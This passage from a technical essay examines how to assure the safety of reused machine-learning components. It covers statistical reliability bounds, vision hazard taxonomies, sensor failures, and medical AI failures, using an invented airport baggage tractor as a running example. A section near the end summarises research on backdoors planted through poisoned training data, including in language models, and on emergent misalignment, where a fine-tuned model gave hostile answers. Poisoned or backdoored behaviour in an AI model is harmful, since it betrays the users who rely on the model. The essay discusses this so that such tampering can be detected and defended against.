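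A lower camera is an even bigger problem, because it can change the failure rate in every condition. The daylight hours in the record, for example, were not recorded from the height of the tractor's bumper. Strictly, then, none of the recorded hours are relevant to the tractor, and the record proves the figure of 1.2 in 10,000 only if camera height makes no difference.

Even without the camera, the result depends on how finely someone divides the conditions. "Night" on a street mostly means people walking upright under lamps or in headlights. If crouching people at night made up 0.1 per cent of the car's encounters and 10 per cent of the tractor's, the ratio for that condition would be 100. A hazard taxonomy can help by suggesting conditions to separate before anyone calculates the ratios.

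### Why testing can't establish very low failure rates

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how reliable a system can be shown to be before it enters service. They used Bayesian inference, which starts with a belief expressed as probabilities and updates it with evidence. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a system with t₀ failure-free hours will survive another t hours is

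t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 without one and a one-in-ten chance of another 9,000. An even chance of lasting a billion hours therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years on one machine. Targets this strict can be reasonable. Civil aviation standards require less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours, and even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have roughly a 10 per cent chance of at least one over 30 years.

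An observer who starts with a stronger belief can reach a stronger conclusion, but that conclusion then comes mostly from the initial belief. To conclude after 1,000 hours of testing that the median life is a million hours, the observer essentially has to believe it at the start.

Littlewood and Strigini looked for other sources of such a belief. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nobody had a prior opinion of the method, the expected chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that chance is 92 per cent, but only if the next product is similar to the previous ten, and software engineers had no convincing way to measure that similarity.

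Fixing faults as they appear improves reliability less and less. In test data from one command and control system, the accumulated running time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one. Littlewood and Strigini also warned that nobody at the time could use reliability figures from one environment to predict those for another.

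Their practical advice was to design systems that don't need such reliable software. British nuclear guidelines at the time never credited safety-critical software with better than one failure in 10,000 demands. The invented tractor follows the same advice. It has a bumper scanner, so its detector only has to meet a target of one failure in 100 encounters, which a team can test.

### What conservative Bayesian inference adds

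An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate, and few engineers could justify one. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only one or two beliefs that they can defend. The analyst then reports the least favourable result from all the prior distributions that fit those beliefs.

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) gives an example for self-driving cars. American drivers have about one fatality per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car does no worse, the classical method requires 275 million miles without a fatality. The conservative Bayesian method requires 69 million if the assessor starts out 90 per cent sure that the car is 100 times better than the target.

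The assessor needs fewer miles because she begins with odds of 9 to 1 that the car is good and has to reach only 19 to 1. In the worst case, the remaining 10 per cent of belief lies just above the target, where bad cars are hardest to tell from good ones. The test must then cover enough miles that a car just failing the target would have only a 9/19, or 47 per cent, chance of a clean record. At the exact American rate, that takes about 69 million miles.

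Applying the method to the invented detector shows how little the road record contributes. Suppose the target is one dangerous failure in a million hours, and the company was 90 per cent sure beforehand that the true rate was 100 times lower. After the detector's 200,000 hours on the road, the company could be only 92 per cent confident that it meets the target on the car. An assessor should spend most of the meeting examining the basis for the original 90 per cent.

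Doubt can also dominate a risk estimate. In an example from a workshop slide (Strigini, 2025), an assessor is 90 per cent confident that the probability of a mishap is one in 10 million per mission, but sees a 10 per cent chance that it is really one in 100. The assessor should then estimate the probability at about one in 1,000. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how wrong an assessment made before operation can be.

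### Confidence for a limited period ahead

The 2022 analysis also changes the question. A regulator deciding whether to allow another year of operation doesn't need a failure rate for all time, only a good chance that the year will pass without a mishap. The prior belief needed is the probability that the system has no dangerous design fault at all. These are the values for 95 per cent confidence in mishap-free operation:

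| Future operation, as a multiple of past operation | Prior belief in no dangerous fault |
|---|---|
| 0.04 | 7% |
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 100 | 95% |

A sceptic can therefore approve a short extension, watch how the component performs, and then approve a longer one. In the last row, the record adds almost nothing because the assessor must already be about 95 per cent sure.

The multiples refer to the whole fleet's operation, so a growing fleet reaches the limit sooner. In one example, five vehicles run for two years without a mishap and the assessor's prior belief is 92 per cent, which supports ten more years with five vehicles. If the maker starts adding ten vehicles a month, the fleet does the same amount of driving in about ten months. Adding three a month for the first year would extend the period to more than fifteen months.

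This is a good way to introduce the invented tractor gradually, but the belief that there is no dangerous fault has to be about the tractor as a whole, because the detector itself is known to miss people. Bishop and colleagues likewise do not expect much initial confidence that self-driving cars on public roads have zero faults. For these cars they use a small non-zero accident rate, an approximation that holds only for a short early period. They also assume that the vehicles keep working in the same way and in the same places, so the count for the tractor would start only when it begins work on the apron.

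### Carrying a record to a new setting or a new model

In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement & Statistical Evidence*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) work out how much confidence in safety an old record supports if engineers can argue that the new situation is no worse than the old one. The new situation may be a different place, a modified system or both.

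In their example, a self-driving car has covered many miles in one city without a fatality and is about to move to another. The company is 90 per cent sure that the car meets a very strict goal, one fatality in 10 billion miles, in each city. It wants 95 per cent confidence that the rate in the second city is below one in 100 million. If it ignored the first city, it would need about 76 million fatality-free miles in the second. If it is 95 per cent sure that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, the formulas give approximately these requirements:

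| Fatality-free miles in the first city | Miles needed in the second |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 81 million |
| 100 million | 44 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |

The old record can therefore save a lot of driving, but the last row looks perverse. It arises because the company's stated beliefs allow for a car that is almost perfect in the first city and slightly too dangerous in the second. As the first record grows, it becomes more likely that the car is almost perfect in the first city, but the stated beliefs don't imply that this makes it more likely to be safe in the second. The company could add such a belief if it had evidence for it.

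The company's confidence in the "no worse" claim matters even more. If the company is only 80 per cent sure of it, the formulas require about 87 million miles in the second city, regardless of how many were driven in the first.

A retrained model needs the same claim, and a better average test score is not enough to support it. Salako and colleagues suggest basing confidence in a modified system on how often similar modifications have reduced reliability in the past. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a company with no other evidence would need 18 retrained releases in a row, each no worse than the one before, to be 95 per cent sure that the next would be no worse either. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, list "proven in use" as one of five possible routes for learned components, but conclude that engineers must revalidate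 the whole system after any retraining.

Relying on the old record is even harder when a component is both moved and retrained. If a team is 95 per cent sure that the new place is no worse and 95 per cent sure that the new model is no worse, it can be only about 90 per cent sure of both without further evidence. In the two-city example, 90 per cent is too low for the old record to reduce the miles required.

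For the invented tractor, nobody could honestly say that a dark apron full of crouching people, seen from a low camera, is no harder than a street by day. But the same argument can be made from a test that is harder than real use. Salako and colleagues describe this as stress testing, in which the test contains more of the difficult situations than real use will. The tractor team could hold all its trials at night, with more crouching dummies than the apron has crouching workers, and then argue that ordinary shifts are no harder.

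### Operational profiles for learned components

An operational profile describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, build a method for image classifiers on it. They define the quantity of interest as the probability that the next random input is misclassified:

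Σ (probability that the input occurs) × (1 if the model gets it wrong, 0 if not).

Nobody can compute this sum over every possible image, so the method estimates it. The team collects images that represent the intended use and uses them to estimate how likely each region of the space of possible images is. It then tests the model on small variations of each image and estimates the share it gets wrong. It weights these shares by the probabilities of their regions and combines them into an overall estimate, with a bound on the uncertainty.

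The variations don't need fresh labels. In the image collections that earlier researchers examined, pictures of different classes were several times further apart than the variations reach, so a slightly altered stop sign is still a stop sign. The team still has to compare each answer with the true label, because a classifier that answers "dog" to every image is perfectly stable but doesn't distinguish between classes.

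Dong and colleagues embed this in a complete safety argument. They use HAZOP and fault trees to derive a tolerable misclassification probability from the hazards of the whole system, then check the estimate against it. Their case studies, which include a simulated underwater vehicle and a physical ground vehicle, show that engineers can trace a system hazard down to tests of individual images, which is more than most safety arguments for learned components attempt. The studies are weaker evidence that the final number would match the failure rate over years of commercial service.

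The method suits reuse because it keeps the profile separate from the model's errors. When the setting changes, a team can estimate a new profile and keep the error shares for the regions that still apply. The earlier calculation of the invented detector's overall miss rate was a crude version of this method with two regions, day and night. The method also works on a finished model, so a team could apply it to a sealed one.

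The method has the same weakness as the hours of past operation. If the team estimates the profile from street images, crouching people at night get almost no weight, so errors on them barely affect the result. To correct this, the team would first have to photograph the apron with the camera at tractor height. Small changes to pixels also don't represent drops on a lens or a half-hidden body well. The method concentrates on classification, but the tractor's detector also has to locate the person.

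### Whether operating history should count

Daniels and Tudor think that engineers trust these statistics far too much. They argue that software doesn't wear out, and that a program that works today may be certain to fail tomorrow. A program with a 16-bit counter can run correctly 65,535 times and fail on the next run. If a program that mishandles leap years had started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020 and failed the next day. They also object that running a million copies for an hour each provides no evidence about the second hour, and that any change to the software restarts the count unless someone can justify keeping the old data. Aviation's DO-178C likewise does not convert software levels into failure rates.

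A deterministic model can still have a failure probability because its inputs are random. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) makes this explicit for an aircraft system that looks for "no entry" signs beside taxiways. Once a trained model has stopped learning, it always gives the same answer to the same image, but nobody knows which image will come next, so its probability of failure depends on how often each image occurs. The leap-year bug fits this account as a condition that never occurred in the old use. The bug is still a problem for anyone who fails to list 29 February as a condition, as most people would.

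The counter poses less risk to a detector that processes each image separately, but it could easily affect the code around the detector, such as a rule that requires five boxes in a row.

Salako and colleagues consider it too strict that IEC 61508 accepts past experience only for an identical system under identical conditions. A small change makes the old record less relevant but not worthless, and discarding it is most wasteful where the targets are so demanding that evidence is always scarce. Researchers are still refining methods for using such evidence cautiously. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, for example, Salako and Muhammad (2025) derive worst-case probabilities that software will keep running without failure.

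Daniels and Tudor prefer better requirements and formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. Tudor's company sells a tool for this. They have a good case for conventional software, because they report that no airliner has been lost in passenger service because software developed to DO-178B failed to implement its requirements. But that argument also relies on operating history, though of a development standard rather than a single program. Their alternative would also be of little use to the tractor's maker, since a proof needs a complete specification, which a pedestrian detector lacks.

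Operating history should count, but only for the conditions the record covers and the modest levels of reliability the hours can support. The 200,000 hours in the invented example would be a fair reason to begin apron trials with a driver ready to brake, but not to skip the night approaches. The tractor's maker should also ask for the incident reports behind the total, because one report of a car nearly hitting somebody kneeling beside a parked van at night would be more useful than thousands of uneventful hours.

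## Which failures of learned models a taxonomy catches and which it misses

When engineers say that a hazard list would have caught a failure, they can mean that the failure fits one of the list's categories, that the category would have led someone to the specific case in their system, or that the entry would have yielded a test that the component fails. A list can easily include the right category without leading anyone to the specific case, or lead them to the case without yielding a test for it.

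In the invented baggage tractor example, almost any list of camera failures has a category for poor light. An engineer gets from that category to the specific case of a worker crouching in an aircraft's shadow only by asking who is on the apron at night and what they are doing there. Testing that case requires pictures of crouching people in the dark, a correct answer for each picture and a pass mark. The Ariane 5 engineers had a category for overflow and had even listed the variable that later overflowed, but nobody ran the test with the new trajectory.

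### A checklist for computer vision

The best evidence in favour of lists comes from *CV-HAZOP*, a 2015 paper by Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues at the Austrian Institute of Technology. They applied the guide-word method to computer vision in general, treating vision as a flow of information in which light leaves a source, crosses a medium such as air, meets objects, enters a camera and becomes data for an algorithm. They call anything that loses information on the way a "visual hazard", although glare on a lens, for example, is strictly a cause rather than a hazard.

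The group divided this flow into seven locations with 52 parameters and combined each parameter with 17 guide words, which gave 884 combinations to interpret. At least three people worked through each location separately and compared their results. According to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, the work took nine experts a year. It produced 947 entries, including some that few engineers would think of unprompted. For example, applying the guide words "where else" to the lens aperture led to an entry about reflections between lens elements. These reflections project the aperture's outline into the picture, where an algorithm may mistake it for an object.

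Six experts tested the list on stereo vision, which estimates distance from two cameras side by side. They judged 289 entries relevant and 552 not applicable, and could not decide on the other 106 from the images alone. They then looked for at least one example of each relevant entry in three popular test datasets.

| Dataset | Image pairs | Relevant entries found | Share of the 289 |
|---|---|---|---|
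| Middlebury 2006 (indoor) | 26 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 (indoor) | 23 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI (roads) | 194 | 76 | 26% |

At least 122 of the 289 entries appeared in none of the three datasets, a minimum that assumes no entry appeared in more than one. Many of the missing entries concerned several light sources acting together, effects of the air, and sensor faults. A researcher's system could have scored well on all three datasets without being tested under these conditions.

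The experts also outlined the affected areas in the images. The group ran six stereo algorithms on the images and counted any result more than two pixels off as an error. In all 18 combinations of algorithm and dataset, the error rate was higher inside the outlined areas than across the whole image, by a factor of 1.05 to 2.23. Randomly placed boxes of the same size had about the same error rate as the whole image, so the size of the areas doesn't explain the difference.

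The KITTI results were erratic because the correct distances came from a laser scanner, and reflections, transparent surfaces and very dark materials disrupt the scanner too. Only 46 per cent of KITTI's pixels had a correct distance, and only 37 per cent did in the outlined areas, so the reference data had the most gaps in the conditions most worth testing.

The study gives limited evidence about learned components because its six algorithms followed rules designed by people, so it could not show failures caused by unsuitable training data. It also had no comparison group of experts who marked difficult areas without the checklist. Experienced people can often see that a mirror or a blank wall will cause trouble, so it is unclear how many of these cases the experts identified because of the checklist.

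### From a general entry to a test image

Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2017) report in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* that general entries were hard to turn into specific test cases because analysts interpreted the same entry in considerably different ways. They therefore rewrote the list for one task at a time. For each entry, the analysts agreed on a single summary of what a test image had to contain. They revised the list after its first use because misunderstandings only showed up then.

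They also set conditions for a usable image. The affected area had to be large enough to matter, such as 1/64 of the picture, and the correct answer for that area had to be available. Where possible, the image should contain only one of the listed problems. A photograph of a crouching worker at night in the rain would be realistic for the tractor, but if the detector failed on it, nobody could tell whether posture, darkness or rain caused the failure.

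A year later the group built a dataset from the list. In *WildDash*, Zendel, Honauer and colleagues collected dashcam videos from around the world, selected about 1,800 frames and rated each frame "none", "low" or "high" for each of ten groups of conditions, including blur, fog and other particles, underexposure, a dirty windscreen and unusual vehicles. The benchmark has 156 hidden test images, 141 of them ordinary driving scenes with difficulties.

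The taxonomy's entries had to be grouped because real footage didn't contain enough examples of each one, and because an image often shows an effect without its cause. Blur, for example, can come from motion or from a badly focused lens. If a model fails on blurred images, an engineer still has to find out which kind of blur the new vehicle will produce.

The group trained three versions of a neural network to label every pixel as road, person, car and so on. It trained two on a similar number of images from different collections, and the third on six times as many. The score, out of 100, is the intersection over union, the overlap measure used for boxes, calculated for each class of pixels and then averaged.

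| Training images | Score on Cityscapes | Score on Mapillary | Score on WildDash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, about 3,000 from Central Europe | 63.8 | 30.3 | 15.4 |
| Mapillary, about 3,000 from around the world | 44.8 | 50.2 | 27.4 |
| Mapillary, 18,000 from around the world | 46.3 | 52.3 | 29.8 |

The hazard list accounts for only part of the fall from 63.8 to 15.4. A change of country and camera was enough to cut the score by more than half on Mapillary, whose pictures mostly show clear weather by day. Training on six times as many Mapillary images gained only 2.4 points on WildDash, which suggests that adding more pictures of the same kind does little to help in difficult conditions.

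WildDash results also can't predict how well the model would perform on a particular road, because the group chose the frames for how difficult they were rather than how common they were.

The other 15 images are negative test cases, which may have no correct labelling as a driving scene. They include an aquarium, a white wall, an anthill, a toy road and an upside-down street. A good system should mark such pictures as invalid or at least report low confidence. These tests take little effort and suit reuse well, because a component in a new place will eventually receive a picture from outside its operating conditions. The tractor team could include the inside of a hangar, a tarpaulin over the lens and the blank side of a cargo container.

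### What later versions of the benchmark found

In *Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Zendel, Schörghuber and colleagues (2022) used the successor to WildDash, which has 5,032 scenes, to check whether images chosen from a hazard list improve a model as well as test it. They trained a network on Mapillary, then fine-tuned it on an equal mixture of Mapillary images and the new scenes. For each condition, they compared scores on affected and unaffected frames.

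| Condition | Loss of score before fine-tuning | Loss of score after |
|---|---|---|
| Road covered, for instance by snow or leaves | 46.6% | 21.0% |
| Particles such as fog or rain | 30.0% | 14.8% |
| Underexposure | 28.4% | 11.0% |
| Dirty, wet or reflecting windscreen | 28.7% | 26.3% |

The list helped a lot with the first three conditions but hardly at all with the windscreen. The average score on the new benchmark rose from 37.6 to 42.2, while the score on the old Mapillary images fell from 35.1 to 34.1. That drop is small, but a team that tested only the listed conditions wouldn't have noticed it.

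The group also tested whether each difference could be due to chance. Before fine-tuning, seven of the ten conditions had an effect significant at the 5 per cent level. A significant effect doesn't isolate a cause, because affected frames can differ from the others in more than one way. For example, a night scene may be dark and also have headlights reflecting off the bonnet.

Lens distortion is an example of a category without a test. Its measured effect was zero, which looks like robustness, but only 0.1 per cent of the frames, or about five, had strong distortion. Zendel and colleagues acknowledge this gap. The public WildDash results page also shows a zero for distortion beside two of its three listed algorithms, and its formula turns any apparent improvement into zero. Someone choosing a detector for a tractor with a wide-angle lens could mistake these zeros for evidence of robustness.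 A results table should give the number of images next to every score.

### When two sensors share a weakness

The earlier tractor calculation allowed the detector to fail in one encounter out of 100 because a bumper scanner missed only one person in 1,000. It assumed that the two fail independently, which *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis* (Zendel, Huemer and colleagues, 2023) gives reason to doubt. LiDAR measures distance with laser pulses, so it depends on light, as a camera does. Five experts went through the stereo-vision list, asked what each entry would mean for a laser, and wrote 136 linked entries.

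They then used image classifiers to find frames with degraded camera images in a public driving dataset of about 41,000 labelled frames. People checked the laser data in each selected frame.

| Camera problem | Frames confirmed | Laser data also degraded |
|---|---|---|
| Overexposure | 2,690 | 228 (8%) |
| Particles, often spray from wet roads | 623 | 426 (68%) |
| Underexposure | 94 | 52 (55%) |

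Overexposure was mostly bright sky, which doesn't impair a laser sensor. Spray was far worse because it hid the road and other vehicles from both sensors. All the scenes were in daylight, so the underexposed frames showed dark objects, and we can learn little about night from them. The annotators judged severity by eye, but the difference between overexposure and spray is too large for that to explain.

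A small share of bad conditions can ruin the calculation for the tractor. Suppose, with invented figures, that spray is present in 2 per cent of encounters. In spray the detector fails in 20 per cent of encounters and the scanner in 2 per cent. Otherwise they fail in 0.6 and 0.06 per cent. Overall the detector still fails in about one encounter in 100 and the scanner in one in 1,000, exactly as the safety analysis required. But both fail together in

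0.02 × 0.20 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.006 × 0.0006 ≈ 0.000084

of encounters, or one in about 12,000. The target was one in 100,000. Separate tests of each sensor would never reveal this, so the team has to test both at once in spray.

In the study's laboratory tests, one low-cost automotive LiDAR showed significant errors at up to 2.2 metres, although its maker gave a minimum working distance of 1 metre. If the tractor's scanner had the same limitation, it would be least reliable for a person standing against the bumper, which is also where the invented reflection filter discards the camera's boxes. The linked list has an entry for objects inside the minimum distance. An engineer who knew about the filter would identify this case almost immediately from that entry, but one who didn't might reasonably conclude that the camera covered the gap.

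### Turning camera faults into requirements

Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, try to derive tests from categories more systematically. They start from a published list of about thirty factors that degrade a car's camera and keep 22, in five groups: manufacturing differences, ageing, use, surroundings, and interactions with the rest of the vehicle. They give each factor a few states; a lens scratch, for instance, may be insignificant, tolerable or bad enough to impair detection. They then list every feasible combination of states within a group and attach each one as a condition to a requirement, such as finding the pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres away.

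This has a clear advantage over a plain list, because an empty row shows that nobody has tested that combination. The number of rows is the difficulty. The five groups have 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 combinations, or 252 in total if a team tests each group separately. If it combines the groups, because an old lens can also be scratched and cold, the number is

72 × 36 × 108 × 12 × 24 ≈ 81 million.

Shahbeigi and colleagues leave choosing the most important combinations to future work. Their position paper uses expert opinion only for illustration, so it doesn't yet show that the rows find failures.

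A taxonomy can miss hazards that its scope excludes, as two omissions show. The source list excludes ghost images caused by surface reflections because they are not a regular form of degradation. The older CV-HAZOP has entries for ghosting and mirrored scenes, so a team that used only the newer list would miss that category. Shahbeigi and colleagues also exclude factors that affect only the frame rate or lead to missing frames, because these don't change the content of each image. That is reasonable for the model alone, but the invented tractor's braking rule requires five boxes in a row, so missing frames could stop it from braking.

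### Failures found after reuse

Epic, a large US supplier of health-record software, provided hundreds of hospitals with a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre. Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. At Michigan it was 0.63.

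At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18 per cent of all stays. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis and raised about 6,100 false alerts. Alerts are most useful when clinicians have failed to give antibiotics promptly, which was true of only 183 of the 843 sepsis cases the model detected.

Since at least 2023, published taxonomies have covered this failure with categories for data that don't represent the new site and labels that don't match the real outcome. These categories were harder to apply here because the model was proprietary and a hospital could not easily find out how Epic had defined the onset of sepsis. Any large hospital did, however, have the records to test the model. Michigan is only one site, and Epic objected that hospitals need to tune the model before using it, but that objection supports making local testing a condition of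 use.

Epic later overhauled the model. The health-news outlet STAT reported in 2022 that the company now recommended training it on each hospital's own data, and that the new version relied less on clinicians' orders for antibiotics. Reducing that reliance was sensible, because an order for antibiotics may show that a doctor already suspects an infection. Local training should reduce the mismatch between sites, but it also gives each hospital its own model. A good result at one hospital is then evidence about the training procedure, and only indirect evidence about another hospital's model.

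Medical device makers can also rely on earlier approvals. Under the FDA's 510(k) route, a maker can get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an earlier one, called the predicate, which may itself have had a predicate. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices and their 510(k) predicate networks* (Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger, 2023) traced these chains for AI devices cleared from 2019 to 2021. More than a third went back to a first-generation predicate without machine learning. In radiology, the AI's task often changed along the chain.

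Each step in such a chain may be small and well argued, but together the steps can add up to a large change. Applying a hazard list only to the latest step would reveal few changes, so it makes more sense to compare the new device's intended use with the setting of the oldest evidence that anyone still relies on.

Muehlematter and colleagues found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI itself. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) reports a broader count of 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 devices, with about 43 per cent of the recalls in the first year after clearance. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common reason, and recalls were more frequent among devices without reported clinical validation. This is consistent with missing tests leading to recalls but doesn't prove it. A recall can concern ordinary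 software or hardware in the same product, and a model that misses patients without anyone noticing may never lead to one.

### Errors that an average hides

A team can test a model on the right kind of data and still miss failures in a group that nobody has measured separately. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that detects a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. Its area under the curve was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 among patients who already had a chest drain, the usual treatment, and 0.77 among those without one.

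The model had probably learned to recognise the drain, so it worked best on patients whom a doctor had already diagnosed. Nobody could have calculated the two figures without going back to the images, because the dataset's labels recorded the collapsed lung but not the drain.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways of finding such groups. Experts can list and label the important subgroups in advance, which amounts to using a taxonomy. They can also look through the model's errors for a pattern, or software can cluster the images and flag clusters with many errors. The first method works only for subgroups that somebody thinks of, and people are poor at noticing what a list leaves out, as the pruned fault trees showed. Reviewing errors can reveal a group that nobody listed, so it should be used alongside a taxonomy.

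The WildDash 2 researchers trained classifiers to find difficult frames automatically. The classifier for unusual vehicles and clothing was correct on 94 per cent of 1,061 frames, but it flagged only 8 of the 64 that contained something unusual. The classifier for underexposure was correct only 79 per cent of the time, but it missed just one of the 68 severely dark frames. A team that compared the two by accuracy would therefore prefer the one that missed most of the frames it was meant to find.

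Two models can also have the same average score but different weaknesses. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained many image classifiers with identical data and code, changing only the random seed. The models scored nearly the same on ordinary test images, but their scores differed much more on pixelated or otherwise degraded images. Models that detect eye disease in diabetics showed the same effect on photographs from a type of camera missing from their training data.

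D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. The training data and the ordinary test do not determine how the model behaves under other conditions, so its behavior there depends on chance. In reuse, results on a list of difficult conditions therefore apply only to the model file that was tested. If the road-car company retrains its hypothetical detector on the same images, the ordinary test score may hardly change while the miss rate at bumper height changes considerably. Stress tests drawn from a taxonomy are the right way to detect such a change.

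### New errors after an update

An update that improves a model's average performance can still break cases that used to work. Suppose a team tests an old and a new detector on the same 10,000 cases. The old one makes 500 errors and the new one makes 400, but 150 of those 400 are on cases the old one got right.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 9,350 | 150 | 9,500 |
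| Old model wrong | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

The new model's error rate is 4 per cent, down from the old model's 5, and the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance. The models differ on 400 cases, of which the new model gets 250 right and the old model 150. If they were equally good, the split would be about 200 to 200, with a standard deviation of 10, so the actual split is five standard deviations away. Even so, the 150 cases that only the old model got right make up more than a third of the new model's errors.

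The effect of the 150 new misses depends on which cases they fall in. Suppose they all involve people half hidden behind baggage carts, who make up 600 of the 10,000 cases. The old model missed 30 of these people, or 5 per cent. If the update fixed none of those misses, the new model misses 180, or 30 per cent. Drivers who have learned that the tractor stops for people behind carts will now be wrong, and they could not tell this from the overall figure.

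A hazard log is a poor source of tests for this failure because it tends to contain the old model's known weaknesses. A test set made up of the old model's 500 errors would show 250 repairs and no new errors. The team also needs cases that the old model handled correctly. A random sample of 300 such cases would have about a 99 per cent chance of including at least one new error, although four or five scattered errors might not be enough to reveal the pattern involving the carts.

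*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "negative flips" for inputs that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. It reduces them by giving extra weight, during training, to examples that the old model got right. A team with two sealed models that it can't retrain can't prevent the flips, but it can count them by running both models on the same images, so it should keep the old model file after the update.

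A taxonomy helps mainly after the team has counted the new errors. Sorting the 150 errors by posture, lighting and position would quickly show that they all involve carts. A list entry for "model update" only reminds the team to make the comparison.

### Pretrained models and inherited tampering

Someone who tampers with a model's training data can plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a chosen trigger appears. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted one in a recogniser for US traffic signs, using triggers such as a small sticker on the sign. They then retrained the model for Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting buyer might. The backdoor partly survived, and accuracy fell by an average of 25 per cent when the trigger was present.

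Most recent lists have a category that covers backdoors. Qi and colleagues use the guide word "perturbed", and Shahbeigi and colleagues include malicious attacks among their camera factors, with the states "true" and "false". Neither entry helps the buyer find a particular backdoor, because the buyer doesn't know what triggers it. Ordinary tests don't help either, since a good backdoor doesn't change the results when the trigger is absent. If a certain yellow patch on a vest made the invented detector overlook its wearer, 300 night trials without that patch would all succeed.

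Large pretrained models are more open to tampering because their makers collect text and images from sources that anyone can edit. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The number hardly changed with model size, even though the largest models were trained on far more clean text, which undermines the assumption that a huge training set dilutes a small amount of bad data. The planted behaviour was harmless gibberish, so the result doesn't show that dangerous behaviour would be as easy to plant or would survive further training.

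Fine-tuning can also do damage without an attacker. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, a large language model, on 6,000 examples of computer code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. This rate doesn't carry over to ordinary fine-tuning, because the researchers chose data with a harmful flaw and questions that brought out the effect. But an engineer who fine-tunes a model for one task will naturally look for hazards in that task, so a hazard list may miss damage that appears elsewhere, as it did here.

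In a vehicle or robot, the unrelated behaviour may not matter if the rest of the system never uses it. A hidden change can do harm in fewer ways in a detector that only outputs boxes than in a general model that reads signs, plans a route and talks to the driver. Zheng and colleagues recommend a similar restriction for foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many tasks. In their design, the model helps build an explicit description of the scene but does not directly control the vehicle, and other software reasons about that description. They also argue that tests of accuracy, variety of inputs or activity inside the network give limited evidence about the whole system's safety. A score on labelled pixels only partly reflects requirements such as avoiding collisions, which concern objects and distances.

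### Failures that arise between entries

Unforeseen interactions are hard to catch with any list because each part of the failure may already have its own entry. The invented reflection filter and the scanner's minimum distance could both be listed without anybody noticing that they are dangerous together. The 947 entries of CV-HAZOP alone form almost 448,000 pairs, far too many to discuss.

Analysts who start from the hazard, as the system-theoretic approach recommends, have far fewer entries to compare. They still won't find interactions that nobody could foresee, so some of the evidence has to come from trials of the complete vehicle and from monitoring it in use.

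The marks in the table are judgements based on the studies above. They assume a competent team that uses the published lists and knows its new site, but has only the finished model.

| Failure type | Category on the list? | Leads to the specific case? | Yields a test that detects it? | Evidence needed beyond the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted conditions | Yes | Often | Yes, if suitable images exist | Images or trials from the new site, and how often each condition occurs there |
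| Sensor change | Yes | Often | Partly | Trials with the new sensors in their final positions, including conditions that degrade several at once |
| Label error | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely, because test labels may share the error | A second, independent labelling and the original definition of each label |
| Subgroup error | Usually only in general terms | Only if somebody names the subgroup | Yes, once somebody has named it | Results for each subgroup and a review of individual errors |
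| New errors after an update | Sometimes | Rarely | Only by chance | Outputs of the old and new models on the same cases, including those the old model got right |
| Inherited tampering | Yes | No | No, unless the trigger is known | A trustworthy history of the data and model file, or training from a trusted source |
| Unforeseen interaction | Often for the parts, seldom for the combination | Rarely | No | Analysis that starts from the system's hazards, trials of the whole vehicle and monitoring in use |
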